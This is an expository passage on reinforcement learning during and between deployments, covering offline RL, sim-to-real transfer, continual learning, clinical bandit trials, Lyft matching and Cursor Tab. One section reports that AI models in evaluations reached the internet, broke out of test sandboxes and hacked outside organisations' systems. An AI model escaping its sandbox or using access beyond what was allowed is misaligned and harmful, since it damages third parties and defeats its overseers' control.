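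Such exploration can also provably reduce the number of real episodes from exponential in $H$ to polynomial, but the theorem requires a very accurate simulator. With ten features, two actions and 20 steps, the simulator's probabilities must be right to within about one in a million. At that accuracy, by the simulation lemma, transferring the policy directly would lose less than 0.001 in reward, so the test with the puck is stronger evidence than the theorem.

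### Learning from records

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent receives a fixed set of records and must find the best policy it can without further interaction. For example, it can learn from records of human driving without controlling a car. The records show what happened after the actions people took, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this problem with a concentrability coefficient. In its simplest form, this is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the pair would occur under the best policy to how often it occurs in the records. Suppose the cleaning robot has a year of records from a robot that always docked when its battery was low. The records contain no information about $\beta$, the probability that a low battery lasts through another room. If cleaning on a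 low battery is the better choice, the coefficient is infinite, and the robot can't improve on the old policy without further assumptions.

When the records contain only a little data on an action, the agent should usually be pessimistic about it. Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.7 over 1,000 records, while option B appears three times, with a reward of 1 each time. With 95% confidence, A's true average is at least 0.66, but B's may be as low as 0.29, so a pessimistic agent chooses A. A live learner could try B and soon find out if it was worse, but an offline learner can't check. The pessimistic agent will therefore keep choosing A even if B is better.

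*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that with pessimism an agent can do about as well as any policy that the records cover well. Without pessimism, the guarantees hold only if the records cover every policy under consideration. As in behaviour cloning, one mistake can also lead to others once the agent reaches states that the records don't contain, which Microsoft Research called "cascading failures" in 2020.

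Real records often come from cautious policies, which makes it hard to learn a better policy from them. *NeoRL* (2021) tested several offline methods on limited records of this kind, and all but one failed to beat simple imitation or the policy that had collected the data. Using records to pick the best of several trained policies was hardly better than picking one at random. Methods have since improved. On the successor benchmark, NeoRL2, a method in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) had the highest total score among eight methods, including simple imitation.

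Records can be more useful when they include failed attempts. Yu and colleagues trained a robot to pinch a cube, using 40 demonstrations, all on the right side of the table. After practice in simulation, it succeeded 30% of the time. They then added ten clumsy attempts on the left side, none of which picked up the cube. Imitation alone worked no better than before, but after practice in simulation the robot succeeded 64% of the time. The new attempts, which a person still had to make on the real robot, contained movements towards the left that further training could build on.

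### A head start, then live learning

An agent can also learn first from a simulator or records and then continue learning in live use. This should shorten the early period of poor performance, but the switch to live use can itself undo what the agent has learned.

Many methods train two neural networks, a critic that estimates the value of each action and a policy that shifts towards actions with high estimates. When a robot moves from a simulator to the real world, many of the critic's estimates become wrong. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic overestimates. This takes the robot into situations where the critic has even less data, so the critic's errors grow.

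The remedy is to update the critic many times before changing the policy much. If each update removes 5% of the critic's remaining error, 95% of the original error is left after one update and 36% after 20. In more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot, As and colleagues found that the policy did not improve when it was changed after every critic update. Changing it once per 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps, improved it on all three. Keeping old data also helped, as did running the original policy for a while before learning began.

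One robot was an arm that had to use a camera to find a cube and then lift it. After training in simulation, it could find the cube but often failed to grasp it. About ten minutes of training on the real arm made it succeed almost every time. However, a person had to reset the robot after each episode, and a failed grasp does little harm in this task.

The early losses can last much longer. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) followed a simulated hopping robot through a million steps of further training. Its performance dropped sharply at first, recovered later, and ended above its starting point, so evaluating only the final policy would miss the early losses.

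Nobody can reliably tell in advance which pretrained policy will improve, so *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats several candidates much like the arms of a bandit. After each episode, the algorithm trains the policy just used and forecasts how well it will do with more training. It then picks the next policy using an upper confidence bound on these forecasts. This reduces the interaction spent on unpromising candidates, but the agent still has to try the candidates in the real environment.

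### Learning between deployments

A designer can also deploy a fixed policy, collect data from it, retrain it offline and deploy the new version. This gives engineers time to test each version, but the agent can't respond to new data until the next version is deployed.

The 20-step lock shows how much the number of versions can matter. If the learner must plan a whole batch of episodes before seeing any results, it can learn the first ten buttons in one batch by trying all 512 combinations of the first nine. One of these reaches the tenth step, where pressing either button reveals which is right. A second batch of 512 finds the other ten buttons in the same way.

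| Number of batches | Episodes that are enough to learn the code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 |

Updating a bandit learner in a few batches can also be nearly as good as updating it constantly. Vianney Perchet and colleagues proved in 2016 that with two options and $M$ well-chosen batches, worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, this is 464 with two batches (exploring, then committing), 193 with three and 136 with four, compared with 100 for a learner that updates after every round.

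These results assume that the environment stays the same from one batch to the next. Gazi and colleagues point out that health technology and the people who use it can change a lot within a few years. The results of one trial may therefore not apply to users of the next version.

Faster cycles reduce this problem. Cursor Tab, the code-completion tool, handles about 25 to 33 million requests in each cycle of one and a half to two hours, and online learning raised its acceptance rate by 28%. Each batch therefore gives plenty of data about the current policy, but a bad update could affect tens of millions of requests before the next update.

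### Should an agent ever stop learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that training before or between deployments can't replace learning during them. They start from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent. An agent may therefore be unable to represent the best policy, or to find it with the time and computing power it has.

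An agent that keeps adjusting can do better than one that settles on a fixed policy, even in an unchanging environment, if its observations leave out part of the state. Behdin and colleagues cite this 2007 result by Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver. It partly answers the objection that limited capacity alone may not require endless learning, since an agent in an unchanging world could find the best policy within its reach and stop. For example, a cleaning robot that can store only one suction setting and can't sense the type of floor may do better by readjusting in every room than by keeping a compromise between carpet and tiles.

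One objection is that a well-trained policy may generalise well enough without further learning. SCORE supports this, with a success rate of 89.9% on the real robot without further practice there. Behdin and colleagues reply that such a policy can adapt only within the range of its training, a limit that SCORE also illustrates. Yu and colleagues used simulation to adapt a bottle-grasping policy to carrots, raising its success rate from 22% to 67%, but the same approach failed with a cup-grasping policy that had never learned to pinch. A policy with a memory could also adapt during use without changing its weights, as language models do in bandit problems. Behdin and colleagues accept that this may count as continual learning, and consider it an open question whether a limited memory is enough.

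The next premise is that the world changes after deployment, in four ways:

- The agent's own actions change it. When Lyft sends a driver across a city, fewer drivers are left for the next rider nearby.
- It changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons or wear in a robot's joints.
- People change what they want from the agent, or new regulations do.
- Situations arise that were not in the training data.

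Behdin and colleagues tested the effect of wear on a simulated pendulum that an agent has to swing upright and hold there. Friction in the joint increased over 250,000 steps. One agent learned throughout, and every 30,000 steps the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. With constant friction, the later copies did as well as the learning agent. With increasing friction, they got worse because they had not learned to push hard enough. The result held across 30 runs, although the researchers say that tuning the learning rate might reduce the difference.

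The pendulum changed quickly compared with the time between copies, and many real systems change more slowly. If a fixed policy loses 1% of its reward per month and engineers retrain it every three months, the average loss is about 1.5%. Continual learning is then worthwhile only if its exploration and mishaps reduce reward by less than that. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a form of continual learning if the agent decides when to retrain. They object mainly to people deciding, since people may not notice that a policy has become outdated. Their own example, Cursor Tab, retrains in cycles, so much of this disagreement is about how often to update and who decides.

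The argument also requires that the agent still receive a reliable reward signal, and many deployed agents do not. A robot vacuum cleaner in a factory can have sensors that measure how well it cleans, but in a home it gets feedback only occasionally. Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced monitored MDPs in 2024 to describe such cases. In a monitored MDP, every action still earns a reward, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it.

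Suppose a robot's owner rates its work only when she is at home. If the robot treats a missing rating as a reward of 0, it will learn that cleaning an empty flat is pointless. It should use the ratings it does receive to predict the missing ones. This works only if the situations with and without ratings are similar enough. If nobody ever rates a certain kind of work, the robot may have no way to learn its value. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and apply their conclusion only to agents with a reliable reward signal.

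They conclude from these premises that the best agent never stops learning. The main objection to acting on this conclusion is that fixed policies are easier to test. Engineers can try a fixed policy in thousands of situations and record how it fails, but the results may no longer apply once the policy changes. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy becomes less safe as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that engineers can switch to.

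That reply is convincing for gradual changes such as rust. It is weaker for rare disasters, because an agent that learns only from rewards would first have to experience one. A fixed policy could instead ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Continued learning can also do harm, as it did when robots lost skills they had learned in simulation. The case for continual learning is therefore strongest where the world changes faster than engineers can retrain the agent, feedback is reliable and mistakes are easy to reverse.

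### When practice has real consequences

Training outside live use is safe only if the agent's actions there don't affect the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

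Both companies then restricted internet access. OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and later restored a more limited form of code execution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that stops a test if a model unexpectedly gains internet access.

A sandbox is useful because it allows a large amount of practice, but more practice also increases the risk from a small flaw in the sandbox. If one run in 100,000 affects something outside the sandbox, a million runs will produce about ten such events. Cutting off internet access reduces this risk but makes practice less realistic for an agent that will later work online, which may widen the gap between its performance in training and in use.

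## What systems that learn in live use have shown

Doctors have to try a new treatment on people to find out whether it works on them. Laboratory studies and old records help, but eventually some patients get the worse treatment while doctors learn which is better. This problem motivated Thompson, who argued in 1933 that doctors could begin to favour the treatment that looked better before the evidence was conclusive, sparing some patients the worse one.

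### Newborns on a heart-lung machine

The best-known attempt at learning in live use began in the early 1980s, when Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns whose lungs were failing. From past records, they expected about 80% of such infants to die with standard treatment. They didn't want to give that treatment to half the infants in a trial, so they assigned treatments by a rule called randomized play-the-winner.

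The rule works like drawing balls from an urn, which starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, the doctors draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add another ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add one for the other treatment.

In the trial that Bartlett's team published in 1985, the first infant got the new treatment, ECMO, and survived, and the second got standard treatment and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for standard treatment. The next ten infants were all assigned to ECMO and survived, so eleven infants in total received ECMO and only one received standard treatment.

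Statisticians disagreed about how strong this evidence was, and the answer depends on the calculation. Suppose ECMO made no difference, so that the second infant would have died and the others lived in any case. The chance that the urn would still have given ECMO to all eleven survivors is

$$\frac{1}{26} + \frac{1}{78} \approx 5.1\%,$$

where the two terms cover the cases in which the infant who died got standard treatment or ECMO. A test that ignores the urn and takes the group sizes as fixed gives 1/12, or 8.3%, the chance that the only death fell on the only infant in the standard group. Thompson's own approach asks how likely it is that standard treatment is better. With a uniform prior for each survival rate, the answer is 1/91, or 1.1%.

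Only one infant received standard treatment, and none of these calculations removes that basic weakness. If that infant was unusually ill, the trial provides almost no evidence about ECMO. Defenders of the trial could cite the earlier records, but anyone who trusted those records enough to accept the result had little need for the trial.

Two later trials used more conventional comparisons. In Boston, doctors assigned infants to the treatments with equal probability until four had died in one group, then gave every later infant the other treatment. In Britain, doctors kept the probabilities equal throughout but stopped recruiting early because the difference between the treatments was clear.

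| Trial, by year of publication | Deaths with standard treatment | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 29 |
| Britain, 1996 | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The British trial settled the question and showed that the Michigan team had been right. But 59% of the British infants on standard treatment died, compared with 32% of those on ECMO, so about 24 more infants died than if all 185 had received ECMO. The statistician Richard Royall made a similar criticism of the Boston trial, arguing that its doctors already had good reason to think ECMO was better when they assigned infants to standard treatment.

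Play-the-winner would have saved fewer of these lives than the Michigan result suggests. In the long run, the share of patients it assigns to ECMO equals the death rate under standard treatment divided by the sum of the two death rates. With the British rates, that share is 65%, far below Michigan's eleven in twelve, and would have prevented about seven deaths in a trial of 185 infants. Michigan's lopsided split was partly luck, and it left very little to compare ECMO with.

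Adapting was possible at all because feedback came quickly, since doctors soon knew whether an infant had survived. Nothing made the exploration cheap.

### Keeping a health app random enough

A phone prompt carries far less risk, so an app can experiment. According to Gazi and colleagues, the first trial of the walking app HeartSteps had no learning algorithm and sent suggestions at random, with probability 60%. The team used the data to build a single model of how a suggestion affects later activity. The next version ran a separate bandit algorithm for each person and added the model's estimate of later effects to the reward. Learning those effects live for each person would have taken more data than one person could provide.

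The app also never became certain of its choices. Liao and colleagues kept the probability of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1, using the rule

$$\phi(\pi) = \min\big(1-\epsilon_0,\ \max(\pi, \epsilon_1)\big).$$

If the algorithm computes a probability $\pi$ of sending a suggestion, the app sends it with probability $\phi(\pi)$, which is at least $\epsilon_1$ and at most $1-\epsilon_0$. These limits prevent the algorithm from settling permanently on one policy and let researchers analyse the data afterwards.

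The second benefit is easy to quantify. Suppose researchers compare average step counts with and without a suggestion over $n$ decisions, where the app sent one with probability $p$ and step counts have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the estimated difference is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right).$$

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 requires 1.6 times as many decisions for the same precision, and raising it to 0.99 requires 25 times as many. An app that almost always makes the same choice leaves almost no evidence about whether that choice was right, which was also the problem in Michigan.

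If the probability of sending a suggestion is capped at 0.8, the app withholds one in five from users even when suggestions help. Gazi and colleagues accept that this probably lowered the immediate reward in HeartSteps, in exchange for better data for designing the next version. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a future activity app that sets the probability of each suggestion by a vote among several value estimates, and limits that probability in the same way.

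### Oralytics

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its first trial, which enrolled 79 people from Los Angeles dental clinics for 70 days each. Twice a day, a version of Thompson sampling decided whether to send a prompt, and an electric toothbrush recorded the result. The reward was a score for brushing quality. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), the designers subtracted from this score a penalty for prompting someone who had recently received many prompts, with a stricter limit for people already brushing well.

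Each person provided only 140 decisions, so the algorithm pooled everyone's data and updated one shared policy every Sunday. Pooling was needed because brushing scores are noisy; the designers assumed each score had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. If half of one person's decisions are prompts, the estimated effect of a prompt has a standard error of about 10.5 seconds. Data from 72 people reduce this to about 1.2 seconds, provided that prompts affect everyone similarly.

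Pooling everyone's data into one policy gives up some personalisation. Trella and colleagues checked this trade-off by using the trial's data to simulate it 500 times. Simulated participants averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing per session with pooling and 69.4 with a separate policy for each person. The difference is bigger than chance would explain but too small to matter for dental health, so the result mainly suggests that pooling did no harm.

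It is hard to tell whether the algorithm learned anything, because random choices can produce convincing trends. Trella and colleagues examined 16 kinds of situation. For each, they reran the algorithm in simulations where a prompt had no effect in that situation, and compared its estimates of how much prompts helped with those from the real trial. In the trial, the algorithm came to favour prompts on evenings when someone had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. Its estimate rose well beyond what the simulations produced, so it had probably learned something real. A similar trend for mornings, among people who had received more prompts, looked just like those in the simulations.

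According to its registration entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, the trial's main purpose was to find out whether sending a prompt improves brushing. Trella and colleagues leave that question to a separate analysis. No participant was assigned to a version of the app without a learning algorithm, so the trial can't directly measure how much the learning helped.

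The algorithm also had no control over when prompts were sent. It decided only whether to send one, and the timing depended on when people had said, at the start, that they usually brushed. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that people had brushed before the prompt arrived in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days in which they both received a prompt and brushed. The algorithm could not fix this by learning who needs a prompt.

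Their new trial therefore learns the timing for each person and sends prompts with a fixed probability of 50%. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of the learned times came within three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% of the times people had provided themselves. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the app sent prompts at the learned times and some people may have brushed because of them. These early results also don't measure whether people brushed better, which is the purpose of good timing.

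### When the learner breaks down

Live learning also adds ways for an app to fail. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for all of a person's remaining days and stored it on their phone. The learning service went down twice, affecting 23 people in November 2023 and 24 in January 2024, but their phones followed the stored schedules. If the service couldn't prepare a schedule, it chose each prompt with 50% probability. It stored damaged data but didn't learn from them.

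Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, compare this with MiWaves, an app trial for people who use cannabis. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm didn't receive the new list, so it gave one person the treatment it had chosen for another. The developers fixed this within a day. On other occasions the server ran out of memory and the algorithm crashed. Its fallback was to keep using the last policy that worked, or to choose at random if that failed too.

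Random choice is a good fallback here because an unnecessary prompt does little harm and the random choices produce data that researchers want. It would be unsuitable for an infant on a ventilator, where a wrong choice could cause serious harm.

### Does the learning help?

Testing whether learning helps people requires comparing an app that learns with one that doesn't. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, PEARL, which had 13,463 Fitbit users. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which owns Fitbit. One group got no messages. The other groups got one a day, chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by a learning algorithm. The algorithm picked one of six themes and either morning or afternoon, and its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours. It pooled all its users'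 data and retrained weekly.

After one month, the group whose messages were chosen by a learning algorithm walked 296 more steps a day than people who got no messages, 218 more than those who got random messages and 238 more than those whose messages followed fixed rules. At the planned test after two months, its lead over the group without messages was 210 steps, and its leads over the other two groups were no longer statistically significant. The trial therefore gives good evidence that learned messages are better than none, but the evidence that the learning itself adds anything is limited to the one-month results. The main analysis included only 7,711 of the people enrolled, and 86% of them were women.

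Exploring did little harm in PEARL because users could dismiss a bad message in a second, and thousands of people gave feedback every day. StayWell, a text-message programme for depression and anxiety, had less feedback to learn from. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,121 adults to messages chosen by an algorithm, messages chosen at random, or only a daily question about their mood. Depression scores fell by about 25% across the whole trial over 60 days, with no significant difference between the groups. Some of that improvement may have happened anyway, since people often join these programmes when they feel worse than usual.

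The algorithm fitted a separate model for each person. Each day it had seven options, including sending nothing, and three times of day, which made 21 combinations to compare in 60 days. The message counts suggest that it barely personalised the messages. People in the algorithm's group received each option about eight times on average, as did people who received random messages, and nobody in either group received any one option more than 18 times. If the algorithm had identified a best option for someone, it would have sent that option far more often. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well personalised messages would work. A coding error also sent the wrong messages to 97 people in the algorithm's group, and the researchers had to remove those people.

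### Matching drivers with riders

Companies with many users can avoid this shortage of data. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders handles hundreds of millions of matches a year, and Behdin and colleagues describe it as the first documented one to learn from live results. In Lyft's own 2024 account, Xabier Azagirre and colleagues explain that the system continually estimates how much a driver can expect to earn later from each place and time, and takes this into account when choosing matches. For example, a driver might have a choice between a $12 trip to a quiet suburb, where they can expect to earn $5 afterwards, and a $10 trip to the city centre, where they can expect to earn $9. The trip to the centre is worth more, at $19 against $17.

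Lyft tested the new system with switchback experiments, in which a whole city uses one system for a while, then the other, and so on. It couldn't simply use the new system for half the riders in a city, because both halves would draw on the same drivers. If the new system took the best-placed drivers, riders in the other half would wait longer, and the new system would look better than it was. After weeks of switchback tests in most of its markets, Lyft introduced the system everywhere in 2021. It credits the system with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in revenue a year.

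That is a large sum, but over 200 million matches it comes to only 15 cents each. A learner operating on a small scale could never detect such a difference. A bad match also does little harm, usually wasting a few minutes of someone's time.

In a switchback test, each system's results partly depend on the other's decisions. For example, a driver whom the new system sends to the airport is still there when the old system takes over. Tests lasting weeks also can't show how drivers will change their habits over a year. And because Lyft compared the new system with the old one, the tests don't separate the benefit of learning live from the benefit of considering future earnings at all. To separate them, Lyft would have to compare the new system with a copy that uses the same method with last month's estimates.

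### Code suggestions

Cursor Tab learns even faster. Cursor adjusts the model's parameters directly in the direction that would have earned more reward. Behdin and colleagues point out that this method needs data from the current model, and the data go out of date as soon as the model changes. Cursor therefore retrains the model often.

The reward has to teach the model when to keep quiet as well as what to suggest. In Cursor's own account from 2025, Jacob Jackson and colleagues give an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns

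$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

on average, so the model should show it only if $p$ is above 25%. As with a greedy bandit learner, a model that keeps quiet doesn't find out whether it was right to, so it must sometimes show suggestions it is unsure of.

Cursor Tab's acceptance rate rose 28%, but it also made 21% fewer suggestions, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. If programmers accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79, and rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49. The improvement was that programmers were interrupted by fewer unwanted suggestions.

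Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it ten minutes later, and a model can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only obvious edits. The comparison with the previous model doesn't show how much of the gain required live learning, since training once on a large set of recorded responses might have achieved some of it.

Still, this is close to an ideal case for learning in live use. A bad suggestion distracts the programmer for only a moment. The programmer reviews every edit before accepting it and responds within seconds, and Cursor can replace a bad model within hours.

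### Robots

A robot can't gather data at Cursor's scale, because it collects experience no faster than it can move, and a mistake can break something. For years, engineers dealt with this by running many robots for long periods. Behdin and colleagues cite a grasping system that needed 580,000 real attempts, which later work cut to 5,000 by training in simulation first.

In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot without a simulator. The robot started on its back with no prior training and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without anyone resetting it between attempts. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up quickly. The robot learned a model of its own dynamics from experience and did most of its practice inside that model, so each real step provided far more training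 than it would have alone.

The robot could learn in live use for an hour because it was small and could fall over without much damage. It could also recover from a fall by itself, and the regret bounds for a single unbroken stream require this kind of recovery. The learning took place in a laboratory, so it doesn't show what would happen on stairs.

When a task is delicate, a human supervisor can make learning safer. Jianlan Luo and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms to do tasks such as assembling furniture and inserting computer parts while a person watched and could take over if an attempt was going wrong. The robots learned from these corrections and from their own attempts. They reached nearly perfect success within one to two and a half hours, and on average succeeded about twice as often as robots trained only to imitate people. Like the advisor in delegative reinforcement learning,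 the person prevents damage and shows the robot how to recover. But because someone has to watch every attempt, the method is much less practical for a robot that keeps learning for years than for one trained in an afternoon.
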